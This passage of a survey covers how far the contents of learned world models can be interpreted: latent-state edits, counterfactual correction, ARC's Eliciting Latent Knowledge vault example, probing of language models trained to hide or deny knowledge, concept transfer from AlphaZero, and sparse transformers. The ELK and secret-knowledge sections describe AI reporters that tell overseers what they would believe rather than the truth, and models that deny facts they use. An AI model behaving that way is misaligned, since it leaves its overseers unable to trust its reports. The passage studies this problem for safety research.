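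Large video models have a similar weakness. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) reports that models which generate realistic videos of robots often ignore small differences in the actions, although a slightly different reach can decide whether a gripper grasps a cube or knocks it away. The researchers added small random changes to a real robot's commands and recorded what happened. They then trained the models so that features of the generated videos varied with those changes in the same way as features of the real ones. If g is the size of a change, measured from its average, and φ is some feature of the video, the training penalises

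(average of g × φ(real) − average of g × φ(generated))²

A model that moved an object left whenever the real one moved right could match the average video, but it would incur this penalty. On one robot arm, the correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The images also became more realistic.

### Editing the latent state

A what-if question can also change the state instead of the action. To ask what would happen if a ball were moving faster, an analyst can edit the latent state and let the model continue from there. The edits to IRIS described earlier changed the model's next prediction, but nobody checked whether the predicted future matched what the real environment would do from the corresponding state.

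Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, made that check with a small model of two discs bouncing around a box. Its latent state has 192 numbers. They found the edits as follows:

1. Run the model on two histories that are identical until one moment, when one disc has a different velocity along one axis. Subtract one latent state from the other.
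2. Do this 1,024 times, and find the few directions in latent space that account for most of the differences.
3. Fit a formula that takes the current positions and velocities and the requested change in velocity, and gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. Make the edit once, then let the model run for 12 steps without any further observations.

The edit is

z* = z + Uc

where the columns of U are the directions and c lists the distances. Researchers call it low-rank because U has so few columns. One or two directions were not enough, but four were (the researchers did not try three). They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained models. In two of them, between 87 and 100 percent of the edits met all the criteria. The third fell short in cases without collisions, where only 71 percent did. The same four directions also worked when a request changed a disc's velocity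 along both axes, although the formula had come only from changes along one.

A predicted future that resembles the requested one is weak evidence that an edit worked unless other edits fail to produce it. Liu and Chen compared each edit with no edit, a random edit of the same size, an edit meant for the other disc and an edit meant for another moment. For velocities, only the intended edit worked. When they tried to change a disc's position, the intended edit passed the basic test in all three models, but so did no edit and a random edit, because the test was too easy.

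This is the best evidence so far that an analyst can ask a what-if question by editing a latent state, but the conditions were favourable. The model received positions and velocities as numbers, so it did not have to infer velocities from images, and its training data included examples of edited trajectories.

### Why the useful directions move

In *Compact but Moving* (September 2026), the same two researchers, Chen and Liu, followed an edit after it entered the model. They found that one step later, only 1 to 14 percent of the difference it made, measured by squared length, still lay along the original four directions.

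A pendulum shows why we should expect this. If someone changes the pole's velocity but not its angle, a moment later the angle also differs from what it would have been, and that difference changes as the pole swings. A direction in latent space that meant "faster" at the start therefore can't describe the whole difference later.

The difference was still compact, however. Chen and Liu calculated where the model's own dynamics would carry the four directions:

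U(k) = J(k−1) … J(1) J(0) U

Each J is a table of how small changes in one latent state affect the next. The transported directions captured 87 to 97 percent of the difference after one step and did about as well after 12 steps. When the researchers restarted the model from the unedited state plus the change this calculation predicted, it usually kept more than 85 percent of the original edit's benefit. An LSTM, which has a different internal structure, behaved similarly with six directions.

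The calculation assumes that an edit's effect is proportional to its size, but real edits can be too large for this to hold. When Chen and Liu used one linear map to predict the effect of a full-sized edit on the next eight steps, the typical error ranged from 19 to 116 percent of the effect. Errors were larger when the edit changed a collision.

The original directions, found at step 7, also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, so an analyst can reuse them to make a new edit at a nearby step. But to trace or undo an edit made several steps ago, the analyst needs the transported directions, which depend on the path the model has taken since the edit.

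### Counterfactuals with a hidden disturbance

As the icy yard example showed, the answer to a counterfactual question depends on hidden circumstances that transition probabilities don't determine. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on recorded transitions can't overcome this, however much data or capacity it has. *WhatIf* (2026) states the same limit for robots that handle objects. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), developers commonly treat a generated video of a car taking another action as a counterfactual, even though the model ignored what the recorded outcome reveals about that particular drive.

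*Counterfactual World Models* also offers a simple correction for many physical systems. It takes the outcome that really happened and adds the difference that the model predicts between the two actions:

ẑ(a′) = z(observed) + f(z, a′) − f(z, a)

Suppose a model predicts that a boat heading east will travel ten metres east, but a hidden current also carries it three metres south. If the model predicts that the boat would have travelled ten metres north had it headed north instead, the corrected answer is seven metres north, because the same current would have pushed it three metres south.

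The correction works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. It can fail in collisions, or when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. For example, a worn motor that delivers half the commanded force causes a larger error for a larger command, so the error from one action doesn't carry over to another. In four simulators that met the conditions, the correction raised R² for the true counterfactual outcome from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent, without retraining the models. Recorded data alone can't confirm that the conditions hold, so an analyst needs to know how the disturbance enters the system.

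### Checking an answer before relying on it

On current evidence, the most trustworthy answers are about the next few steps of a simple system in familiar situations, when the model receives exact measurements or the question is about something visible in a single image, such as a position. Comparisons between similar actions are much less reliable when the model learned from images, and so are answers about fast movement or long horizons. A counterfactual answer must be corrected for what really happened, and there must be a reason to think its conditions hold. Edits to the latent state have passed a strict test only for modest changes in velocity in a very simple world.

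Since results vary so much between training runs, it makes more sense to check a particular kind of question than to certify a model. Vakalis's audit suggests a procedure:

1. Before looking at the model's answers, decide which quantity matters, how many steps ahead, and in what range of situations.
2. Confirm that a probe can read the quantity from real states and can also read the real effects of changed actions.
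3. Try a sample of the actions in the environment or a trusted simulator. Compare the real differences between actions with the predicted ones, and with the guess that the action makes no difference.

To check the model's prediction of how far half a second of full torque would move the pendulum, someone would try such pushes from several similar positions, measure how much further the pole moved than it did without them, and compare those differences with the model's. Close agreement would not show that the model is accurate for other positions or longer pushes. Whether a probe can read a quantity also depends on which part of the model it uses. In DreamerV3, Vakalis could reliably read the quantity's current value only from the scores that determine the probabilities of the latent symbols, not from the symbols the model sampled.

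An easier check is to replace the recorded action with another one and see whether the prediction gets worse. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports that this raised the one-step error of a block-pushing model by only about 9 percent, so the model relied on the action only a little. The check can reveal that a model ignores actions, but not whether the effects it predicts are right.

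Developers also train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In PreJEPA, disagreement tracked the real errors fairly well when the actions came from a trained controller (a rank correlation of 0.68), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.03). Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a possible reason in models of the Dreamer type. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar parts of the latent space, where the predictors agreed even though the real environment had moved to a different state. Sometimes these familiar regions were the ones with high rewards, in which case the model also overestimated how well the agent would do.

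## Whether the contents can be put into human terms

People might be unable to understand a world model even if it represents its environment coherently and predicts the effects of actions accurately. The tests so far have mostly concerned quantities that already have names, such as a pendulum's angle or a ball's position. A model of a city or a company would need far more variables, and people may have no words for many of them.

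### A billion unlabelled connections

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn the way the human brain does, expects the contents of a powerful world model to be inscrutable, because the model learns them and they come without labels. People can still understand the algorithms that train and consult the model, because they write those themselves.

Byrnes imagines a world model with ten million nodes and a billion connections, each of the form "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". That connection might mean roughly that a certain brand of tyre often has a certain style of hubcap, but nobody looking at the model would know. A plan would be a list of a few thousand node numbers, and Byrnes asks how anyone could tell from it whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

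He was replying to someone who had suggested running an AI system's plans forward in its world model to see whether they ended in disaster. But the predicted future would also be a list of node numbers, which somebody would have to translate.

The contents would also keep changing. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and revises their world model about five times a second, and expects an AI system of similar ability to do the same. Understanding the model once would be a huge research project, and the results would soon be out of date. A company that kept pausing its system to repeat the work would lose to a competitor that ran 100,000 copies at full speed.

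Byrnes has considered some partial remedies. Developers could train 30,000 small predictors, one for each word in the dictionary, to detect whether the system's current thought relates to that word. These would work much like probes, and he thinks they might add little to the cost of running the system, but he worries that they would give only a small and distorted view of the model. Researchers could also try to match the learned model to a human-readable one, such as Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense concepts. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with gaps on both sides. He finds it mildly encouraging that computers can learn to translate between languages without any translated examples, which suggests that when parts of two world models have the same internal structure, they probably describe the same thing.

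Wentworth is more hopeful, and his work on natural latents gives reasons to expect shared concepts. Byrnes objected that an AI system will probably add concepts to its world model that people can't read, and that it must judge plans that would change the world in important ways, for example by inventing mind uploading. He doubted that people could define the concepts they care about well enough to identify them in any future those plans might create. Wentworth accepted that an AI system will have concepts that people lack, but he expects people to be able to learn them, just as someone who grew up in a desert can learn what snow is.

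Byrnes's argument depends partly on how much human labour the translation would take. Tigges and colleagues found that AI agents can already write useful descriptions of single neurons. Such agents could also keep up with a changing model better than people could, but people would then need a way to check their translations.

### The guarded diamond

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

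In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. The system learns to predict these judgements and searches for actions that will get a favourable one.

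A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect. The predictor may well represent the theft, because it has to predict what will be in front of the camera, but nobody could tell from the video.

An obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's latent state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the correct answers for situations simple enough for them to check. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds what the latent state represents about the diamond and reports it. A "human simulator" works out what the video will show, predicts what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. The table, adapted from ARC's *ELK prize results*, shows how each would answer the question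 about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief replaces it with a picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples include only situations like the first, they can't distinguish the two reporters. If a theft fools the people who write the answers, training will favour the human simulator.

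*Prizes for ELK proposals* makes the same point with two networks of causes and effects, one in the predictor and one in a person's head. Direct translation would match the hidden causes in one network to those in the other. A search for any mapping that works might instead find one that carries over only the observations and leaves the person's network to infer the causes. This mapping may be easier to learn if the two networks divide up the world very differently.

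People have proposed many ways to favour the direct translator. One is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes the two situations in the table and the human simulator does not. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. ARC also doubted that giving the human judges more time or AI assistance would be enough, because a powerful predictor might still represent things the judges could not work out.

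ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has the narrower aim of distinguishing cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts that someone will tamper with the cameras. It proposes detecting when the predictor reaches "the camera shows a diamond" in an unusual way, which may not require fully translating its latent state.

A reporter can also go wrong without simulating anyone. If it is flexible enough, it can find a reading of the latent state that makes all the training answers true, even if the predictor doesn't use the state that way. Large nonlinear probes have the same weakness.

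### Testing whether models report what they know

Researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem in language models by training them to give answers that conflict with the knowledge they encode. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced models that make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

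However, probing is not always the best method. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but said it didn't know the user's gender. A second language model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones needed no access to the first model's internal activity. The researchers wrote the first few words of a reply and let the model continue, and the continuation revealed the secret.

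More capable models may also be easier to question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many of each model's responses to infer how likely it considered an event, then tested how informative it was to ask the model for the probability directly. For the best models, that one answer had more than 90 percent of the predictive value of the full set of responses. Weaker models' answers were much less informative. This is good evidence that capable models state probabilities consistent with the rest of their behaviour, but a human simulator could also be consistent if all its responses reflected what a person would believe.

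Some methods train the model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona with direct access to the model's internal states, instead of training a separate network to decode them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the human simulator more directly. During training, the model learns to answer for evaluators of differing quality, and in use it is asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model has learned how the right answer changes as evaluators become better informed, it might extrapolate beyond the best evaluator people can provide. But it might instead give the answer that a very careful person would reach from the same camera footage.

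Researchers can score these methods only on questions whose answers they already know. *MechELK* (2026), for instance, uses sparse autoencoders to look for hidden knowledge and tests them on factual questions, including 817 that language models often answer with common falsehoods. Success on such questions is encouraging, but the vault problem requires a reporter that is right about things nobody can check, where the human simulator's answers would differ from the truth.

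### When learned coordinates match the true variables

Two latent states can fit the same observations, just as two reporters can fit the same answers. The reversible mixing of the pendulum's 512 numbers was an example. Variables are identifiable when the data rule out all alternatives except trivial ones, such as a change of order or scale. In general, variables that have been mixed nonlinearly can't be identified without further assumptions.

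A small linear example shows what can help. Take two independent quantities, s₁ and s₂, that both follow a bell curve with variance 1, and mix them:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The mixed quantities z₁ and z₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so no amount of data can show which pair is the original. If conditions change so that the variance of s₁ rises to 4 while s₂ stays the same, the original quantities are still independent, but z₁ and z₂ now have a correlation of 0.6. Apart from changes in order and scale, the original pair is the only one that is uncorrelated under both conditions. An analyst who knows when the conditions changed and assumes the original quantities are independent can therefore undo the mixing without knowing what either quantity is.

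Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, apply this idea to video generators. In work published in October 2026, they took diffusion models trained on video, left them unchanged, and trained a small network to turn their latent states into new coordinates. Extra information, such as the time or the commands sent to a robot, does the job of the changing conditions. They prove that with suitable training the new coordinates satisfy

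zᵢ = φᵢ(s_π(i))

where s is the list of true variables, π is some reordering of them, and each φᵢ is a reversible function of a single variable. The main assumptions are:

- No two true states share a latent state.
- The next state depends only on the present state, the extra information and chance.
- Given the present state and the extra information, chance affects each true variable independently.
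- The extra information changes the variables' probabilities in enough different ways, and those probabilities have a certain mathematical form.

The first assumption would fail for a pendulum if the latent state came from a single frame, because one frame doesn't show velocity. The third could fail if a gust of wind pushed two objects at once.

Sandilya and colleagues tested several training methods on simulated videos whose true variables they knew. The table gives results for time-contrastive learning, a method the theorem covers. "State recovered" is the R² of a nonlinear formula that uses all the coordinates together. "Coordinate match" is the average correlation between each true variable and the single coordinate paired with it.

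| Videos | State recovered | Coordinate match |
|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 0.998 | 0.694 |
| Robots | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 1.000 | 0.628 |

The coordinates contained almost all the information about the state, but they did not correspond one to one with the true variables. The functions φᵢ, which the theorem allows to be curved, may explain some of this mismatch. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because cubing a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 lowers its correlation with the original only to 0.92. Sandilya and colleagues note that the method may recover mixtures of variables if the assumptions hold only approximately.

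They also tried to work out which variables affect which others at the next step, and got every connection right for the falling objects. But they first aligned the learned coordinates with the known true variables and told the method how many influences each variable has. An analyst studying an unfamiliar system would have neither piece of information.

Even a perfect match would leave the coordinates unlabelled. For the pendulum, coordinate 1 might be the cube of the angular velocity and coordinate 2 the angle with its sign reversed, and the theorem does not identify which is which. Someone would have to compare the coordinates with measurements, or vary each one and watch how the decoded video changes. Both methods work best when the person already has the relevant concept. The theorem's "true variables" are also just the variables that satisfy its assumptions. Like the states of the unique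 smallest predictive model, they need not be ones that people would recognise.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a concept from examples before anyone has named it. The best evidence that they can learn a neural network's concepts this way comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have.

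AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it chooses a move. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with its activity along a worse one, z⁻. For each concept they looked for a direction v that

minimises ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

so that the preferred line always scored at least as high as the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most of the entries at zero. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) To find advanced concepts, they started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

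Most of the resulting directions were not useful, because they stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version. They trained the earlier version on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then reconstructed each remaining direction from the network's activity, once on AlphaZero's games and once on human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of those left.

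Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
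|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, though, this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for an improvement is weaker than their figure suggests.

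It is also unclear how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the particular concepts. For the earlier version of AlphaZero, lessons based on a concept worked better than lessons based on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues describe no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for the kind of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

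One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, that weakness allowed White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

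The researchers found it hard to say what this puzzle had in common with another puzzle for the same concept. They described the concept loosely, as improving the placement of the pieces in ways that exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and linked it to known ideas such as gaining space. So people may be able to use some of a network's knowledge without being able to state it. That would help a chess player more than a safety inspector who needs to know what a plan involves.

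The study shows that people can learn some unfamiliar contents, but it doesn't show how much of a large world model they could be taught. It covered 13 concepts, selected partly because a network could learn them, and its students were among the best chess players in the world. AlphaZero also looks ahead using the actual rules of chess, so the concepts were about which plans are good rather than how the environment changes. And chess players can test an unfamiliar idea by playing it out to see who wins, whereas the people watching the vault have only the camera.

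## How much performance readability costs

Trained models are so hard to translate into human terms that developers might accept a weaker model that is easier to read. Statisticians were arguing about how much less accurate readable models would be long before anyone trained a world model on video.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Leo Breiman claimed in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict. His main example was the decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions and is easy to follow. When he showed Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, one of them recognised a slow district at once. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, each varied slightly by random choices, and takes a vote. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for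 prediction. In his tests, forests cut the error rate from 17.1 to 6.2 percent on handwritten digits and from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on letters. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, which is roughly what people who probe trained world models do.

The same paper described what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a death. Suppose an analyst builds a predictive model using five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1 percent of the lowest while implying that different variables matter.

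Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more hopeful conclusion from this effect. Her earlier paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), a direct reply to Breiman, argues that if many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple.

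The argument depends on noise, meaning outcomes that the available data only partly determine. A flexible model fitted to noisy data learns chance patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones, so the analyst has to switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier datasets lead to larger sets of good models in this way.

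Rudin saw the effect while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the variables. Because the power engineers could understand this simple model, they could point out problems in the data, and fixing these made the predictions more accurate. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, had similarly told Breiman that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections, but Breiman thought this was an exception.

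Rudin also thinks Breiman made simple models look worse than they are. Breiman judged decision trees by a 1984 method that builds a tree one question at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Modern computers can find small trees that are much more accurate.

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, and mostly to data in tables, such as medical or criminal records. Images and language are different, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and complex networks dominate there. Breiman's own results roughly fit this division. Forests greatly reduced the error on digits and letters, but for diabetes they reduced it only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent. (The fit isn't perfect, since they also halved the error for breast cancer.)

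The rule has exceptions in both directions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct datasets with very few good models. The readable neural network for tables in *XNNTab* (2025) matched opaque models on several datasets but performed slightly worse on others. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes some readable image-classification networks that were as accurate as unrestricted ones. It also reports a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model may do so too.

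Rudin's argument applies better to world models of hospital patients or traffic, where much of what matters goes unmeasured, than to models of most simulators that researchers use. In those simulators, the state and action completely determine what happens next, so noise gives no reason to expect many good models. A simple model may still exist because the environment itself follows a short law, as the pendulum does. Fewer models count as good when the test is a long rollout, because two models can be almost equally accurate over one step and far apart after 40, as the robot-arm programs with the wrong physics showed.

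### Concept bottlenecks and side channels

A common way to make an image classifier readable is a concept bottleneck. One network, f, turns the image into a list of named concepts, such as whiskers and tail. Another, g, predicts the label, such as "cat", from that list alone. Training minimises

L_label(g(f(x)), y) + λ L_concept(f(x), c)

where x is the image, y the correct label and c the correct concepts. The weight λ determines how much the accuracy of the concepts counts.

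*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the concepts limit the accuracy of the label because g receives nothing else. With only whiskers and tail on the list, g could not tell a cat from an otter. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers are often less accurate than ordinary networks. The drop in accuracy depends on the list, and if the concepts fully determine the label, the bottleneck need not reduce accuracy at all.

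Networks can partly get around the limit through leakage. The output for "whiskers" is a number such as 0.83, and its exact value can carry information that has nothing to do with whiskers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people then can't interpret 0.83 as the probability that whiskers are present. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers covered the part of the image that showed a concept. The classifiers still predicted the concept, so they must have been relying on something else.

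Developers can restore the lost accuracy openly by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that pass from the image to the classifier g alongside the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a model that kept nearly the same accuracy with up to 55 percent of its concepts removed. The unnamed numbers must have supplied the information missing from the concepts, so the remaining concepts may explain only part of the model's answers. A side channel can also lead the classifier to ignore the concepts it has, in which case correcting a wrong concept may not change the answer.

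The designers limited this problem by randomly switching off the side channel during training. Its output on pictures of clothes was then nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts were enough to identify, but varied for T-shirts and shirts, which needed more information. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* instead trains g on an opaque model's answers, without a side channel. This can help g make better use of the concepts, but g still cannot distinguish two animals with the same list.

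Designers of world models face the same choice. The Concept-Grounded World Model has no side channel and needed none, because its concepts covered everything that mattered in its games. In the latent states used by Peper and colleagues, the unlabelled numbers are a side channel. A side channel may be more of a problem in a world model than in a classifier, because the transition model uses the whole latent state at every step, so an unlabelled number can change the labelled ones later in the rollout.

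### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a restriction that doesn't require anyone to name concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to be zero. After every training update, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept a smaller and smaller share over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

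To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of internal units, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

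The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that marks where a quotation opens and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list dilutes the average, so they predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as if it were not nested. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about cases the researchers had not used to find the circuit is stronger evidence that they understood it than a plausible description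 would be.

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read, but it made the predictions worse. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. Developers can therefore make up for some of the lost performance by using a bigger model.

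Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. With the same increase, LeWorldModel's training time would grow from about three hours to between about two weeks and four months.

Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the penalty but not remove it, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They interpreted three small circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

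### What single weights do

A circuit explains one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across all of a model's text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a small Python function. They then restored the weight only where the function applied and calculated

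recovery = (L_off − L_f) / (L_off − L_on)

where L is the model's prediction loss with the weight off everywhere, on only where the function applies, or on everywhere. A good description had to recover at least 75 percent of the loss. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 percent, and the function could not apply to more than half of the text.

In a model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text that was not used to choose the descriptions. The fairest comparison is between a sparse model and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6 percent of weights passed, compared with 1.5 percent in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, another dense model, 0.4 percent passed.

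Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable short description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the test. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The low figures for dense models don't contradict Goodfire's claim that most neurons are readable, because a neuron combines many weights and can have a clear function even if none of its weights does.

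These are all language models, so they have no separate transition model. A sparse transition model might also be easier to read, but it would have to stay accurate when its own predictions were fed back in as inputs, which is harder than the task of choosing the right quotation mark.

### A small world model with faithful rollouts

The most direct evidence about world models comes from *world2vec* (October 2026). Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues wanted a model that could control simulated bodies from camera images, follow their physics over long rollouts and eventually yield readable equations. Two of them had earlier introduced latent rollout consistency, which measures how well a rollout agrees with the encodings of what really happened.

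The encoder in world2vec receives three frames, so it can work out velocities. The transition model predicts how fast the latent state is changing, and a small step in that direction gives the next state:

ẑ(t+Δt) = ẑ(t) + Δt · f(ẑ(t), a(t))

Training rolls the model forward for 10 to 40 steps and penalises the distance between each predicted state and the encoding of the real one. The usual one-step training lets small errors go unnoticed until they build up. On CartPole, one variant's one-second consistency rose from 0 percent with one-step training to 95 percent with 40 steps. The model learns without reward from 200,000 frames of random movement, and a planner then looks for actions that lead to the encoding of a goal image.

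The table gives results for the better of two variants. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Model | Parameters | One-second consistency | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| world2vec | 0.3 million | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 18 million | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |

With a small fraction of the parameters, world2vec produced far more faithful rollouts than the other models and beat DreamerV3 on two of the three tasks. Its latent states were also similar across training runs, with an R² of 0.96 after a linear transformation, compared with 0.43 for DreamerV3. An analyst should therefore be able to reuse much of what they learned about one trained model when reading another.

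The comparison of rewards is less reliable. The variant that scored 895 on Reacher chose about eight actions a second. At DreamerV3's rate of 25 a second, it scored 618, below DreamerV3's 792. On Pendulum, DreamerV3's results varied widely between training runs. The systems also learned under different conditions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could practise each task for up to a million steps with a reward, while world2vec learned only from random movements but received a picture of the goal.

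LeWorldModel scored zero for consistency partly because the Reacher version in the table was trained on a different dataset. When Schmidt and colleagues retrained it on their own data, its consistency on Reacher rose to 95 percent, but its reward fell to 21. They think the planner was reaching states that rarely occur in random movement, and that the model's predictions in those states were poor.

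### Why it failed on CartPole

On CartPole, world2vec scored 232 although its rollouts were 98 percent consistent. Consistency can be high when the latent state omits information, because the model never has to predict what is missing. Schmidt and colleagues used a second test, which a predicted state passes if it is closer to the encoding of the right future than to 512 other encodings. The model passed 39 percent of the time on CartPole, compared with 85 percent or more on the other two tasks. Probes support the explanation. They recovered about 80 percent of the variation in CartPole's physical state from this variant, and only 39 percent from the other.

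Learning the state from images seems to be the weak point. When the model received scrambled versions of the exact positions instead of images, it scored between about 700 and 850, depending on how thoroughly the positions were scrambled.

The transition model in these control experiments was an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers, and nobody had named any of the numbers in its latent state, so the low CartPole score isn't a cost of readability. The results show that a world model can be both small and faithful on simple tasks, but not that it is readable. A small, faithful model is a better starting point for someone who wants to extract its laws.

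### Equations in place of the network

The readable version of world2vec replaces that neural network with equations of the form

dz/dt = Ξ θ(z)

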